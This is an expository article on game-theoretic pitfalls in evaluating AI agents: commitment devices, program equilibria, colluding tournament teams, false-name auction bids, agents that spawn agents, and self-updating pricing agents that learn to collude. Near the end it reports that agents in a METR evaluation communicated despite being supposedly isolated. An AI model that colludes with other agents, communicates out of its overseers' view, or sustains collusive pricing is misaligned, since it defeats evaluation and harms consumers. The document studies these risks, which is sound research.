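A "folk theorem" shows that players can sustain a very wide range of outcomes, usually because they meet repeatedly. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) proves such a result for a game played only once, using commitment devices that need not be computer programs. In one example, each spouse in a divorce can send a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. The payoffs are those of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Sending a flexible lawyer is at least as good as any alternative whatever the other spouse does, and if both spouses send one, the lawyers cooperate.

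The theorem applies to any two-player game with finitely many actions. For each such game, there is a single set of devices for which every payoff pair meeting two conditions is the result of some Nash equilibrium in the choice of devices. Some lottery over the game's outcomes must produce the pair on average, and each player must get at least its minimax payoff, which is the lowest payoff its opponent can force on it even when it plays a best response. In a two-player game with randomised strategies, the minimax payoff equals the safety value, which is 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

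For the prediction to hold, the devices must be binding, and each must be able to recognise the other side's device and choose a definite action in response. Both players must also know the game and its payoffs. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends the approach to private information, using devices that reveal information conditionally. Kalai and colleagues also require commitment to be voluntary, so each player can choose an ordinary action that the other side's device cannot observe.

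The proof has to deal with games in which no single outcome is good for both players. Kalai and colleagues give this example:

| | Other fights | Other yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Fights** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **Yields** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Each player can guarantee 2 by fighting. To average 5 each, they need a lottery that chooses one player to fight and the other to yield. If they randomise separately, they will sometimes both fight or both yield, and their best equal payoff is 3.125, when each fights with probability 5/8. Tennenholtz's result covers only independent randomisation, so it does not include a payoff of 5 each.

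The devices in the proof run a joint lottery without a mediator. Each player submits a number between 0 and 1, a fallback action, and a plan that gives a probability for every outcome. If the plans are identical, the devices add the two numbers, drop any whole-number part and use the remainder to select an outcome. For example, the plan might have the first player fight and the second yield when the remainder is below 0.5. If the players submit 0.7 and 0.6, the sum is 1.3 and the remainder is 0.3, so the first player fights and the second yields. If the plans differ, or if either player declines to commit, both play their fallback actions.

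In equilibrium, both players submit the desired plan and draw their numbers at random. Neither can rig the lottery, because adding a fixed number to a uniformly random one and keeping the remainder gives another uniformly random number. Each player draws its fallback action from the strategy that holds the other to its minimax payoff. A player who submits a different plan therefore gets at most that payoff, here 2, and the agreed plan gives at least as much. The available devices cannot react to the other player's fallback action, so a deviator cannot prepare for the specific punishment drawn.

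This construction uses infinitely many devices. A finite set is enough if we round the lottery's probabilities to multiples of 1/n, for any chosen n. But Kalai and colleagues show that, in games whose payoffs are rational numbers, a finite set can exactly support every permitted payoff pair only if those pairs form a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. The permitted pairs in the Prisoner's Dilemma do not form such a rectangle, so no finite table of commitments can contain all the equilibria of its commitment game.

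### Why the base game predicts so little

With the full set of commitment devices, a player in the single-round Prisoner's Dilemma can earn anything from 1, the payoff of mutual defection, to 4⅓ in equilibrium. The player earns 4⅓ on average by defecting with probability two-thirds while the other player always cooperates. The other player then averages 1, the least it would accept.

Suppose the firms in the duopoly choose whole-number outputs from 0 to 12 and the price cannot fall below 0. Either firm can hold the other to zero profit by producing 12. Their highest joint profit is 36, which they earn by producing 6 units in total. The theorem then allows any division of any total profit up to 36. This includes the 16 each predicted without managers, the 18 and 9 when only one owner hires a manager, the 11.52 each when both do, and the 18 each that a cartel would earn.

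When commitment is voluntary, every Nash equilibrium of the base game remains an equilibrium. A player who declines to commit will not react to an opponent's device, so the device can do no more than choose an ordinary action. An evaluator who observes the base-game equilibrium in matches therefore has not ruled out the other outcomes. Without information about how the players choose among equilibria, the evaluator can learn little from the base game beyond which payoffs are feasible and how much each player can secure.

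Adding a few commitment devices to an empirical game doesn't solve this problem, because the predictions then depend largely on which programs the evaluator thought of. If programs cooperate only with copies of themselves, each new program that divides the gains differently can add another equilibrium. An evaluator who includes only the matching program will find payoffs of 1 each or 3 each, while one who adds a program with an unequal division will also find that unequal outcome.

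The players also have to choose among these equilibria. Kalai and colleagues compare this to picking a contract from a large pile, where the deal takes effect only if both parties sign the same one. They consider this hard without communication but fairly likely if the parties can talk first, even if nothing they say is binding. The same agents may therefore cooperate in a test with a chat channel and defect in a test without one.

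### Commitments that the other side cannot see

In these models, a commitment has to be visible to influence the other side. Suppose firm 2 cannot see the bonus of 3 paid to firm 1's manager and keeps producing 4. The manager then produces 5.5, the price falls to 2.5, and the owner earns 13.75 instead of the 16 she would earn if the manager maximised profit.

Katz (1991) shows in *Game-Playing Agents* that hidden contracts leave a game's Nash equilibrium outcomes unchanged if everyone knows that some contract solves the usual problems of motivating an agent, and that the principal and the agent have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz expects these conditions to fail in most real cases. When they fail, a contract written to motivate an agent or share risk may also commit the agent to behave differently towards rivals.

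A 2006 change in American disclosure rules, which required listed companies to publish more detail about executive pay, offers some evidence that visibility matters. Bloomfield (2021), in *Compensation disclosures and strategic commitment*, finds that companies that had large market shares and competed in quantities then added revenue-based pay for their chief executives. Their markets also became more competitive, with higher spending on production and lower margins. Bloomfield (2018) had found no such response among smaller companies or those that compete on price. Companies may have changed executive pay for other reasons, but the theory explains these differences between groups better than a general fashion for revenue-based pay would.

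Koçkesen and Ok argue that even a hidden contract can matter when players move in turn. Their $6 bargaining game has a second Nash equilibrium, in which the responder would refuse $1 and the proposer therefore offers $5. Without an agent, the threat to refuse is not credible, because a responder who was offered $1 would accept it. Katz's result concerns the full set of Nash equilibria, which already includes this outcome. A hidden contract can make the threat credible and so change which equilibrium the players reach.

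In Koçkesen and Ok's version, the proposer sees that the responder has hired an agent but not what the contract says. In some equilibria the responder plays in person and gets $1, and in others the responder hires an agent and gets $5. Koçkesen and Ok consider the second kind more plausible. An agent who accepts $1 is a waste of money, so the proposer should infer that a responder who pays for an agent has chosen a tough one. This argument fails if the proposer thinks the responder hired the agent by mistake, or if the responder can change the contract later.

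AI agents also need a practical way to verify what program the other side is running. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, note that developers may not want to disclose their agents' parameters. Cryptographic proofs could help, but in 2023 they made models the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, take 10 to 20 times as long to run. Monitoring agents and penalising violations adds less overhead, but it may fail when a single violation is profitable enough. Sun and colleagues cite incidents in which attackers exploited this weakness and caused a loss of $20 million.

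An intermediary that enforces commitments may have its own interests. On a blockchain, for instance, the operators who decide the order of transactions can see a trade before it takes effect and place their own trade ahead of it. A model with only the two trading agents would leave out this third player.

### Commitments that the principal can change

Once the proposer has offered $1, the responder and the agent have a reason to change the contract, because accepting would give them $1 to share and refusing would get them nothing from the proposer. A proposer who foresees this will offer $1 despite the tough contract. Gerratana and Koçkesen (2009) explain in *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts* that if the parties can renegotiate without difficulty, contracts support only outcomes that rest on credible threats in the original game.

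The duopoly has a similar problem. If firm 2 produces 3 because it expects firm 1 to produce 6, firm 1's owner can earn 20.25 instead of 18 by producing 4.5. If the owner can secretly remove the bonus after showing it to firm 2, firm 2 has no reason to produce only 3. An evaluator therefore needs to know who can edit a delegate's instructions during a match and whether the other side would notice.

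Economists have found conditions under which a contract still works as a commitment even though the parties can renegotiate it. Gerratana and Koçkesen describe a 1988 model by Dewatripont in which a company signs a contract with a labour union to discourage a competitor from entering its market. The contract can still deter the competitor because the company learns something relevant before renegotiation that the union doesn't know. Bensaid and Gary-Bobo showed in 1993 that commitment can also survive renegotiation when the parties can't transfer payoffs to each other.

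In Gerratana and Koçkesen's own model, the party outside the game cannot see what the first player did. For example, a responder might sign a contract with an outsider who never sees the proposer's offer. If the responder receives a low offer and asks for new terms, the outsider may suspect that the offer was generous and that the responder just wants to pay less. The outsider therefore refuses, and the original threat remains credible. This works in their bargaining example, though renegotiation still removes the contract's effect in a game where two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. Whether a changeable commitment has any effect therefore depends on the game as well as on what the parties can observe.

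### Programs that fail to recognise each other

Comparing programs as texts is simple but brittle. If two developers independently write programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves, even an extra comment in one will make both defect. Both developers then earn 1 instead of 3, although each intended to cooperate with a like-minded player.

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that responds to the other program's behaviour rather than its text. With a small probability ε it cooperates immediately. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies the simulated program's action. This resembles tit-for-tat, but with a simulation in place of the previous round. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other, and the nested simulations stop once a simulated program cooperates immediately. Each program in the chain then copies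 that cooperation, so both cooperate even if their texts differ.

With ε = 0.05, Oesterheld's program cooperates 5% of the time with a program that always defects. The defecting program therefore earns 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2 on average, less than the 3 it would earn by cooperating. Unlike the matching program, Oesterheld's program also cooperates with one that always cooperates.

Simulation-based programs are more robust, but they support a narrower range of equilibria. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2025) finds some that support many more equilibria than Oesterheld's, but proves that such programs cannot support every outcome in Tennenholtz's folk theorem unless they can use shared random numbers. Simulations also take time to run. Tennenholtz avoided questions about running time by using a language without loops, in which every program must stop. *Program Equilibria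 and Discounted Computation Time* allows more general programs and reduces players' payoffs according to the time they use. An evaluator who lets agents submit programs therefore has to choose a programming language and a time limit as well as the payoffs, and both choices affect which equilibria are possible. These choices matter more now that language models can write such programs.

### Commitments that conflict

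Some conditional commitments contradict each other, and others allow more than one outcome. Kalai and colleagues imagine two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. If the promise refers to the competitor's final price, each shop must charge $50 less than the other, which is impossible. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, if both players promise to do whatever the other does, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit the promises. If one player promises to match and the other promises to do the opposite, no outcome fits.

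Kalai and colleagues solve this by making each device respond to the other device, not to the action the other device selects. In the example, each shop would undercut the price printed in its competitor's advertisement, so both would charge $450. This is simpler than the hierarchy of responses to responses that Howard proposed in 1971.

Bastianello and Ismail let players condition their commitments on actions, but treat contradictory or ambiguous commitments as a disagreement, which gives everyone the worst payoff in the game. With two players, this yields another folk theorem. With four or more, every outcome of the base game can become an equilibrium, even one in which a player gets less than its safety value, because players can choose commitments so that anyone who deviates alone causes a disagreement and gains nothing. The rule for handling contradictions, which is not part of the base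 game, can therefore determine which outcomes are stable.

A rule that always produces an outcome can still produce a bad one. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, describes two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a contested resource. If verifying a commitment takes time, both may lock in this demand before either sees the other's commitment. In the fighting game, if the two players submit different plans for sharing the gains, they resort to fallback actions that give them 2 each instead of the 5 each they would get from an equal plan.

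The parties can reduce this risk by talking before they commit or by using contracts that take effect only when both have signed. The Center on Long-Term Risk also studies safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to the bargaining process that leave every party better off whatever strategies they started with. The parties must adopt any of these remedies before they make incompatible commitments. A simulator that processes commitments one at a time and reveals each immediately would never produce the conflict the Center describes, because the second agent would always see the first's demand before making its own.

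## What goes wrong when one agent can field many?

A payoff table fixes the number of players before anyone chooses a strategy. Delegation and commitment give the existing players more strategies, which adds rows and columns to the table. An agent that creates another agent adds a player, so the analyst needs a new table. If each player has three strategies, two players have nine possible combinations of strategies, while three players have 27, and each of the 27 has three payoffs. The analyst can't work out any of those payoffs from the original table, because none of its matches included a third player.

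Extra agents can change the results even when every match has the same number of players. In a round-robin tournament, every program plays every other in a two-player match, and its score is its total across all its matches. Someone who enters many programs therefore chooses a large share of everyone else's opponents, which affects their scores.

### A tournament with 112 entries from one university

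In the 1980s, Robert Axelrod ran two tournaments for programs that play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and tit-for-tat won both. Graham Kendall and his colleagues reran the competition in 2004. They kept the usual payoffs, added a second event in which noise sometimes reversed a program's move, and invited researchers to enter more than one program. The University of Southampton (2004) announced that its researchers had won with a group of agents that colluded instead of competing.

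Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007), in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament*, explain the design. Each team had one leader and many helpers. The programs could not read each other's code, as Tennenholtz's matching program does, so they opened every match with a fixed sequence of moves that told teammates who they were. After that, their behaviour depended on the opponent:

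| | Against the leader | Against a helper | Against an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leader** | cooperates | defects | plays tit-for-tat |
| **Helper** | cooperates | cooperates | defects |

In a match of 200 rounds, a leader can score almost 1,000 points against a helper. Helpers defect against outsiders, so an outsider soon has to defect too and scores about 200. Each helper can therefore add about 800 points to the leader's advantage over outsiders, even though the leader plays no better against the outsiders themselves.

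Southampton entered four teams of 28, so it supplied 112 of the 223 programs. *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, by Slany and Kienreich, who had entered a rival team, lists the scores from the event without noise. Southampton took the first three places with 117,057, 110,611 and 110,511 points, and the best program from outside the university scored 100,611. Many of Southampton's helper programs finished at the bottom of the table, according to *New Tack Wins Prisoner's Dilemma* (Grossman, 2004).

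The opening signal was the hardest part to design. Without noise, about seven moves worked best, because outsiders sometimes match a shorter signal by accident and a longer one wastes rounds. With noise, both programs also have to get through their signals without an error. If a signal has L moves and each move goes wrong with probability γ, the chance of this is

(1 − γ)²ᴸ.

When noise flips each move with probability γ = 0.1, two teammates recognise each other 53% of the time with a three-move signal but only 23% of the time with a seven-move signal. The Southampton researchers reduced this problem with error-correcting codes, which add redundant moves so that a program can still identify a signal with a few errors. A 15-move code that corrects up to three errors raised the recognition rate to 89%.

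A team does not need to be large to win. Rogers and colleagues ran noisy tournaments with 18 standard programs, among which tit-for-tat ranked sixth. When they added a team of one leader and four helpers, the team won 96% of the tournaments. The leader averaged 2.57 points a round, compared with 2.10 for the ordinary tit-for-tat program in the same field. After its opening signal, the leader treats outsiders as tit-for-tat does, but an evaluator who saw only the scores would conclude that its strategy was 22% better.

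### How the organisers responded

Kendall told Grossman that nothing in the rules precluded Southampton's strategy and that he thought it would be impossible to prevent collusion between entrants. But the organisers had already limited Slany and Kienreich, who submitted a leader with more than 10,000 clones as helpers and were allowed only one clone. Slany and Kienreich estimate that 100 more helpers would have raised their best leader's score from 96,291 to 196,291, while each program outside the team would have gained only 20,000. By the same arithmetic, 26 more helpers would have beaten Southampton, so the organisers' decision about how many clones to admit probably determined who won.

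In 2005, the organisers capped entries at 20 per institution and added a separate league limited to one program per team. The cap did not discourage collusion. More researchers entered teams of programs than in 2004, and three teams had a program in the top four of the main event without noise. Southampton won the noisy event again.

*An Analysis of Derived Belief Strategy's Performance* (Au, 2006) recalculated the results of that noisy event without some of the helpers. Three entrants had each submitted a leader with 19 helpers. When Au removed nine or more helpers from each team, one of Au's own programs, which had no helpers, rose from third place to first. Au reused the recorded matches, so the ranking changed even though no program played differently. Au had also entered 20 programs, but they cooperated with outsiders, and removing most of them lowered most other programs' scores. A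 limit on the number of entries would treat Au's programs the same way as the teams of leaders and helpers.

A limit on entries also works only if the organisers know who is behind each one. Slany and Kienreich submitted one of their teams under the name of an invented Romanian student, and the organisers apparently did not notice. Slany and Kienreich later suspected that the winner of the single-entry league had secret helpers, because two low-ranked programs kept cooperating with it while it defected. They then found that the same two programs had done this with their own entry, without any arrangement, so they decided that their suspicion was probably wrong.

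Slany and Kienreich also prove that no general procedure can take the source code of any two programs and decide whether one will end up defecting while the other cooperates. The proof depends on programs that might run forever, so it matters less in a tournament with a time limit, where the organisers can run the match to find out. But they still would not know whether the programs had colluded, because a program that always cooperates produces the same pattern against one that always defects.

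Another remedy is to run the tournament repeatedly and remove the lowest-scoring program each time. This is moderately effective without noise, because helpers score badly and drop out. It can backfire with noise, because ordinary programs then find it hard to keep cooperating, while helpers still cooperate reliably with each other and tend to rank just below their leader. When Rogers and colleagues removed the program with the lowest total over all rounds so far, the win rate of a five-program team rose from 96% to 100%. It fell to 55% when they used only the latest round's scores, which depend more on luck.

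### One bidder under two names

Helpers in a tournament affect the leader's total through separate matches, whereas one bidder can enter a single auction under several identities. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, call bids made this way, for example from different e-mail addresses, "false-name bids".

They study the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction, which sells several goods at once and lets people bid on combinations. The auctioneer chooses the allocation with the highest total of reported values. Each winner then pays for the loss it causes the others, which is

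(the most the others could have had without this winner) − (what the others get with it).

Suppose two goods are for sale. A rival offers 7 for the pair and nothing for either good alone. Another bidder values each good at 6, so the pair is worth 12 to it. If it bids under one name, it wins both goods. It pays 7, the value the rival loses because of its bid, and gains 5.

Now the bidder registers twice, and each identity offers 6 for a different good. Together they still outbid the rival. If either identity were absent, the rival would win both goods, for a value of 7. With that identity present, the other participants get a value of 6, all of which goes to the second identity. Each identity therefore pays 7 − 6 = 1. The bidder pays 2 in total and gains 10.

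The bidder can do even better by exaggerating. If each identity offers 7, the others have 7 whether or not that identity takes part, so neither identity pays anything.

| Bidder's approach | Total payment | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| One name, offers 12 for the pair | 7 | 5 |
| Two names, each offers 6 for one good | 2 | 10 |
| Two names, each offers 7 for one good | 0 | 12 |

A bidder with only one name can never gain by misreporting its values in a VCG auction, so an evaluator who gives each agent one seat would correctly find that honest bidding has zero regret in that game. Once the bidder can register twice, the same honest bid has a regret of at least 7 against this rival.

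In this example, the goods still go to the bidder who values them most, and only the seller loses. But suppose the bidder values each good at 3. The rival should then win, because the pair is worth 7 to it and only 6 to the bidder. By offering 7 for each good under a separate identity, the bidder wins both and pays nothing. This strategy is risky if other bidders might appear, because the bidder could then pay more than the goods are worth to it.

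The auctioneer cannot detect the trick from the bids, because two unrelated people who each want a different good and value it at 6 would submit the same bids as the two identities. Those two people would each properly pay 1. VCG is safe from false names under a condition that Yokoo and colleagues call concavity, which roughly means that a bidder adds no more value when more competitors are present. The example violates this condition because an identity that offers 6 for one good adds nothing to the total value when only the rival is present, but adds 5 when the other identity is there too.

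Auctioneers can instead use rules that are false-name-proof, meaning that no bidder gains by using extra identities. In the example, the auctioneer could sell the two goods only as a pair, to the highest bidder, at the second-highest bid. A bidder would then gain nothing by splitting into two identities. But two real people who each value one good at 6 would lose to the rival, and the goods would produce a total value of 7 instead of 12.

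Yokoo and colleagues prove that every false-name-proof auction has some cost of this kind, because none always produces an efficient allocation. Iwasaki, Conitzer and colleagues (2010), in *Worst-case efficiency ratio in false-name-proof combinatorial auction mechanisms*, measure how large it can be. Under mild assumptions, no false-name-proof auction of m goods can guarantee more than

2/(m + 1)

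of the highest possible total value. That is two-thirds for two goods and about 18% for ten. They also give an auction that achieves this bound when each bidder wants only one particular combination of goods. These figures describe the worst case, so the usual loss may be much smaller. If there is a limit to how much more the goods are worth together than apart, an auctioneer may do better to keep VCG and tolerate some false names, because VCG then still secures a constant fraction of the possible value.

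### Games in which agents create agents

The tournament teams and the bidder chose how many agents to field before play began. In *Fluid-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sharma, Precup and Perkins (2026) study games in which an agent can create others during a match. Each agent has a "spawn" action in addition to its ordinary moves. An "alive" function takes the current state s and returns L(s), the set of agents that exist in that state. Spawning adds one agent if L(s) contains fewer than N agents, and has no effect if it already contains N.

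Sharma and colleagues prove that every such game has a Nash equilibrium by turning it into a game with a fixed number of players. All N possible agents are players from the start, including those that nobody has created yet. The actions open to agent i in state s are

all of its usual actions, if i is in L(s), and only "do nothing", if i is not in L(s).

The enlarged game includes agents that do not exist yet as players who earn zero and cannot affect the game. Spawning an agent changes the state to one in which that agent has a real choice. A 1964 theorem by Fink covers games with finitely many players, states and actions, and allows the available actions to depend on the state. It guarantees that the enlarged game has an equilibrium, and ignoring the agents that are not alive gives an equilibrium of the original game.

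The proof needs the cap N, because without it the enlarged game could have infinitely many players and Fink's theorem would not apply. Suppose two firms divide a prize of 100 in proportion to the number of agents each fields, and each must field at least one. If agents cost nothing and there is no cap, a firm always gains by adding another agent, so the game has no equilibrium, even with randomised strategies. With a cap of ten agents per firm, the game has an equilibrium in which both field ten and earn 50 each.

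Even when an equilibrium exists without a cap, the cap can change it. If each agent costs 1, the contest has the following equilibria:

| Most agents per firm | Agents each firm fields | Each firm's earnings after costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 49 |
| 10 | 10 | 40 |
| No limit | 25 | 25 |

An evaluator who caps each firm at ten agents to save computing time would predict earnings of 40, but firms without that cap would earn 25. To find out whether a cap affects a prediction, the evaluator can raise the cap and see whether the agents still use every place.

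Sharma and colleagues tested whether learning algorithms can use the spawn action well. In one game, predators on a 21-by-21 grid hunt 42 prey, and it takes two predators to catch one. The team starts with two predators and can grow to ten. When the predators split the reward for each catch and creating a predator carried a 10-point penalty, an algorithm that trains the team on its total reward settled on about six predators. Algorithms that train each predator on its own reward gave predators little incentive to create more, because every new predator reduced the others' shares.

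The researchers then gave every living predator the full 5 points for each catch and raised the penalty for adding a predator to 50 points. A catch was now worth 10 points in total to a team of two and 50 to a team of ten. The best choice was to grow to ten, and the algorithm that trains on total reward did so. Two algorithms that train each predator independently failed to reach that number. An evaluator who adds up rewards this way gives a team credit for having more members, even if it catches no more prey.

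The algorithms also learned when to create an agent and which kind to create:

- In a version of the hunting game with between 20 and 80 prey, a team that chose its own size performed about as well as the best fixed team at each number of prey, after the researchers charged the fixed teams for their extra members.
- In a foraging game, agents can collect an item only if their combined skill levels are at least as high as the item's level. The team started with agents at levels 1 and 2 and needed a total of 5 for the hardest item. New agents inherit their parent's level, so the cheapest solution is for the level-2 agent to create exactly one more, and three of the four algorithms learned this.
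- In a maze, one agent could reach the goal alone when a gate was open. When the gate was closed, it needed a second agent to stand in the water and form a bridge. The agents learned to create a partner only when the gate was closed.

All of these experiments use a single cooperating team, and the prey follow fixed rules. The experiments show that agents can learn to choose their numbers, but not how spawning affects a contest between two learning teams. They also suggest that searching for opponents that exploit spawning may be difficult for evaluators, because simple exploration often left the learners stuck with far too few or far too many agents. To address this, Sharma and colleagues randomly varied the starting number of agents and the cap during training.

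### One controller behind several players

In the equilibria of these games, every living agent counts as a separate player. The equilibria are stable when one agent changes its strategy, but a principal who controls several agents can change all their strategies at once.

*Who Is Really Playing?* studies this problem for AI models that advise large populations. Clients meet at random to play a base game with several roles, such as buyer and seller, and follow their model's advice. Each model tries to maximise the total payoff of its own clients. The paper's result described earlier, that the meta-game and the base game have the same equilibrium outcomes, holds when each model advises clients in only one role. A model that advises only buyers cannot influence the sellers they meet, so it can only choose a best response to the sellers' behaviour, as an independent buyer would.

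This changes when one model advises both sides of the same match. Suppose that clients play a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1. A large model advises 90% of the clients in each role, and a small model advises the other 10% and tells them all to defect. The large model's clients then earn, on average:

| Large model's advice | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Everyone cooperates | 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7 |
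| One role cooperates and the other defects | 0.9 × 2.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 2.3 |
| Everyone defects | 1 |

The large model should therefore tell its clients to cooperate, because they mostly meet each other. The small model should keep telling its clients to defect, because they then earn 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6 on average. This is an equilibrium between the two models, although mutual defection is the only equilibrium between independent players. It doesn't require repeated play, binding promises or any way for clients to recognise each other.

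An evaluator who treats every client as a separate player would wrongly conclude that cooperation is unstable, because a client of the large model could raise its own payoff from 2.7 to 4.6 by defecting alone. The evaluator would also wrongly conclude that universal defection is stable, because no client could gain by changing its move alone. But the large model could raise its clients' average from 1 to 2.7 by changing its advice in both roles. The same mistake would lead an evaluator to dismiss the Southampton helpers. A helper that cooperates with its defecting leader earns 0 a round when it could earn 1 by defecting, so nobody would choose that strategy for an agent that plays only for itself.

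Controlling more players can help or hurt a model, depending on the game. *Who Is Really Playing?* proves that in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a model with a large enough share of clients earns less per client than its smaller competitor in every equilibrium. In a three-player game that rewards those who choose the majority action, the larger model always earns more per client. In another game, a medium-sized model can do best. An evaluator therefore needs to know how many players each model controls.

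These predictions assume that models try to maximise the total payoff of all their clients. Developers now mostly train models to help each user individually, so a model that advises both sides might still tell everyone to defect. If the models do pursue their clients' total payoff and interact repeatedly, many more outcomes become possible. The paper proves a folk theorem for this case, even though the models cannot tell which model advised an opponent.

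To check whether an outcome is stable, an evaluator has to test joint changes by all the agents that one principal controls. If a principal controls three agents with ten strategies each, there are 27 ways to change exactly one agent's strategy and 999 ways to change at least one. Testing each agent separately requires far fewer tests, but it is reliable only if the agents act independently. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that supposedly isolated agents in an evaluation had communicated with each other.

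## What does a test show about agents that rewrite themselves between matches?

A score applies only to the version of the agent that played the match. If the agent then rewrites its code, the next match tests a different program. The agent's full strategy is therefore its first version and its rule for producing later ones, and two agents that start with the same program may have very different rules.

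Suppose two agents both start with tit-for-tat in the ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. The first never changes. The second replaces its program after each match with the best response to the program its opponent has just used. Each agent earns 30 points in its first match against a frozen tit-for-tat program. From the second match onwards, the rewriting agent earns 32 points per match because it defects in the last round. An evaluator who used a pool of frozen opponents would conclude that rewriting helps.

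When two rewriting agents play each other, both defect in the last round of their second match and earn 28 each. In the third match, both defect in the last two rounds and earn 26. Their scores keep falling by 2 points a match until the eleventh, when both defect throughout and earn 10. An agent's eventual score per match is:

| | Other never changes | Other rewrites itself |
|---|---|---|
| **Never changes** | 30 | 27 |
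| **Rewrites itself** | 32 | 10 |

In either pure equilibrium of this game, one agent rewrites itself and the other does not. A payoff table for the frozen programs is not enough to predict this, because an evaluator also needs to know how each agent gets from one program to the next.

### A starting policy and a rule for changing it

*Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* defines strategies in this way to study whether pricing agents will collude. Each agent has an internal representation Z, such as a table of estimated profits. A decoding function φ turns Z into a policy, and an update function ω revises Z after each round:

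policy at time t = φ(Zₜ), and Zₜ₊₁ = ω(Zₜ, Sₜ),

where Sₜ is the latest state of the game, here the prices both firms have just charged. The starting policy comes from pretraining, which can take as long as it needs. The update rule operates during the test, when mistakes cost the agent money.

Pretraining can produce any number of policies, each with any number of possible update rules, so the researchers use two measures to sort policies into groups. Both are based on V(π | π′), the payoff that policy π accumulates against policy π′, with later rounds discounted and the total averaged over all starting states.

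- **Paired cooperativeness** is the pair of values V(π | π′) and V(π′ | π). Both are high if the two policies cooperate well with each other.
- **Cooperative robustness** uses the same two values, but π′ is now a best response to π. If there are several best responses, it is the one that leaves π with the least. Two high values mean that π can sustain cooperation even with a selfish opponent. A low value for π and a high one for the opponent mean that the opponent exploits π. If both are low, π is hard to exploit but gains little from cooperation.

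A toy example compares tit-for-tat with Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, a program that repeats its last move after a good result and switches after a bad one. Each cooperates fully with its training partner, so both have high paired cooperativeness. But the best response to tit-for-tat is to cooperate, while the best response to Win-Stay, Lose-Shift is to defect every time. With the usual payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, Win-Stay, Lose-Shift alternates between cooperating for 0 points and defecting for 1 against a constant defector, so it averages 0.5 points a round while the defector averages 3.

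The researchers gave each program a slow and a fast learning rate and compared payoffs after 80 rounds. In the equilibrium they found, tit-for-tat keeps its policy while Win-Stay, Lose-Shift updates its own, and the two cooperate. The result could change if the researchers instead drew a program that always cooperates, which belongs to the same exploitable group as Win-Stay, Lose-Shift. In the main pricing experiments, they therefore repeated the analysis with 40 sets of randomly drawn policies.

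### When pricing agents collude

In the pricing experiments, two firms repeatedly choose among 15 prices, which run from just below the competitive price to the price a monopolist would set. With production costs of 1 per unit, each firm earns 0.22 a round under competition and 0.34 under full collusion. The collusion index shows how far the firms have moved between the two:

(average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

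The first set of agents uses Q-learning. A Q-learning agent estimates the long-run profit from each price, given the last pair of prices, and usually charges the price with the highest estimate. After each round it moves one estimate towards what it just observed, and the learning rate sets how far. The researchers pretrained 500 pairs of agents and sorted the policies into three groups: less colluding, colluding but exploitable, and robustly colluding. They combined each group with learning rates of 0.5, 0.05 and 0.005, and added a learner with a random starting policy. They never matched a policy with its own training partner. A test lasted 10,000 rounds, or about three months if firms change prices every 15 minutes.

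When both firms have costs of 1, they are in equilibrium if both use exploitable colluding policies that learn fast, and the index reaches about 70%. In a mixed equilibrium that also includes robust policies, the index reaches about 50%. Collusion can therefore be stable even when each firm chooses its policy and learning rate in its own interest and the two have never trained together.

Tests of frozen policies would not have shown this. Policies paired with their original training partners score above 80% with little or no adaptation, but most randomly matched policies earn less than the competitive profit if they cannot adapt. Testing a learner only against learners of the same type would also mislead, because the randomly initialized learner reaches about 65% in that test, but most of the pretrained strategies exploit it.

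The best learning rate depends on the starting policy. An exploitable colluding policy that learns at a rate of 0.005 instead of 0.5 earns about 0.011 less per round against the equilibrium mixture, or 9% of the difference between competitive and monopoly profit. Robust policies lose nothing against that mixture by learning slowly.

Changes in costs or in the length of the test also change the equilibrium. The table gives the share of each group in the mixed equilibrium:

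| Setting | Less colluding | Colluding but exploitable | Robustly colluding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both costs 1, 10,000 rounds | 0% | 49% | 51% |
| Both costs 1, 3,000 rounds | 17% | 0% | 83% |
| Both costs 0.8, 10,000 rounds | 23% | 25% | 53% |
| Unequal costs, firm with cost 1 | 0% | 24% | 76% |
| Unequal costs, firm with cost 0.8 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

A shorter test leaves less time to adapt, so firms do better with policies that are robust from the start. Lower costs make it more profitable to undercut a rival, and collusion declines even though the firms could gain more from it.

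When costs are unequal, the firm with lower costs prices competitively and hardly adapts. The two firms earn about 0.19 and 0.36 a round, compared with 0.17 and 0.31 under competition and 0.30 and 0.44 under full collusion, so they get about a quarter of the possible gain. In an earlier experiment by Calvano and colleagues, firms with a larger difference in costs got 75.9% of the possible gain, but both used the same algorithm and settings. Letting each firm choose its own strategy removed most of that collusion.

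The results also depend on which learning rules are in the table. The second set of agents used upper confidence bounds (UCB), a method that favours options whose profits are high or still uncertain. These agents colluded more than the Q-learners, and in equilibrium they earned about 0.30 a round. The Q-learner with a random start had done badly against other Q-learners, but when it was added to the UCB agents, it could exploit most of them and made up about half of the new mixed equilibrium.

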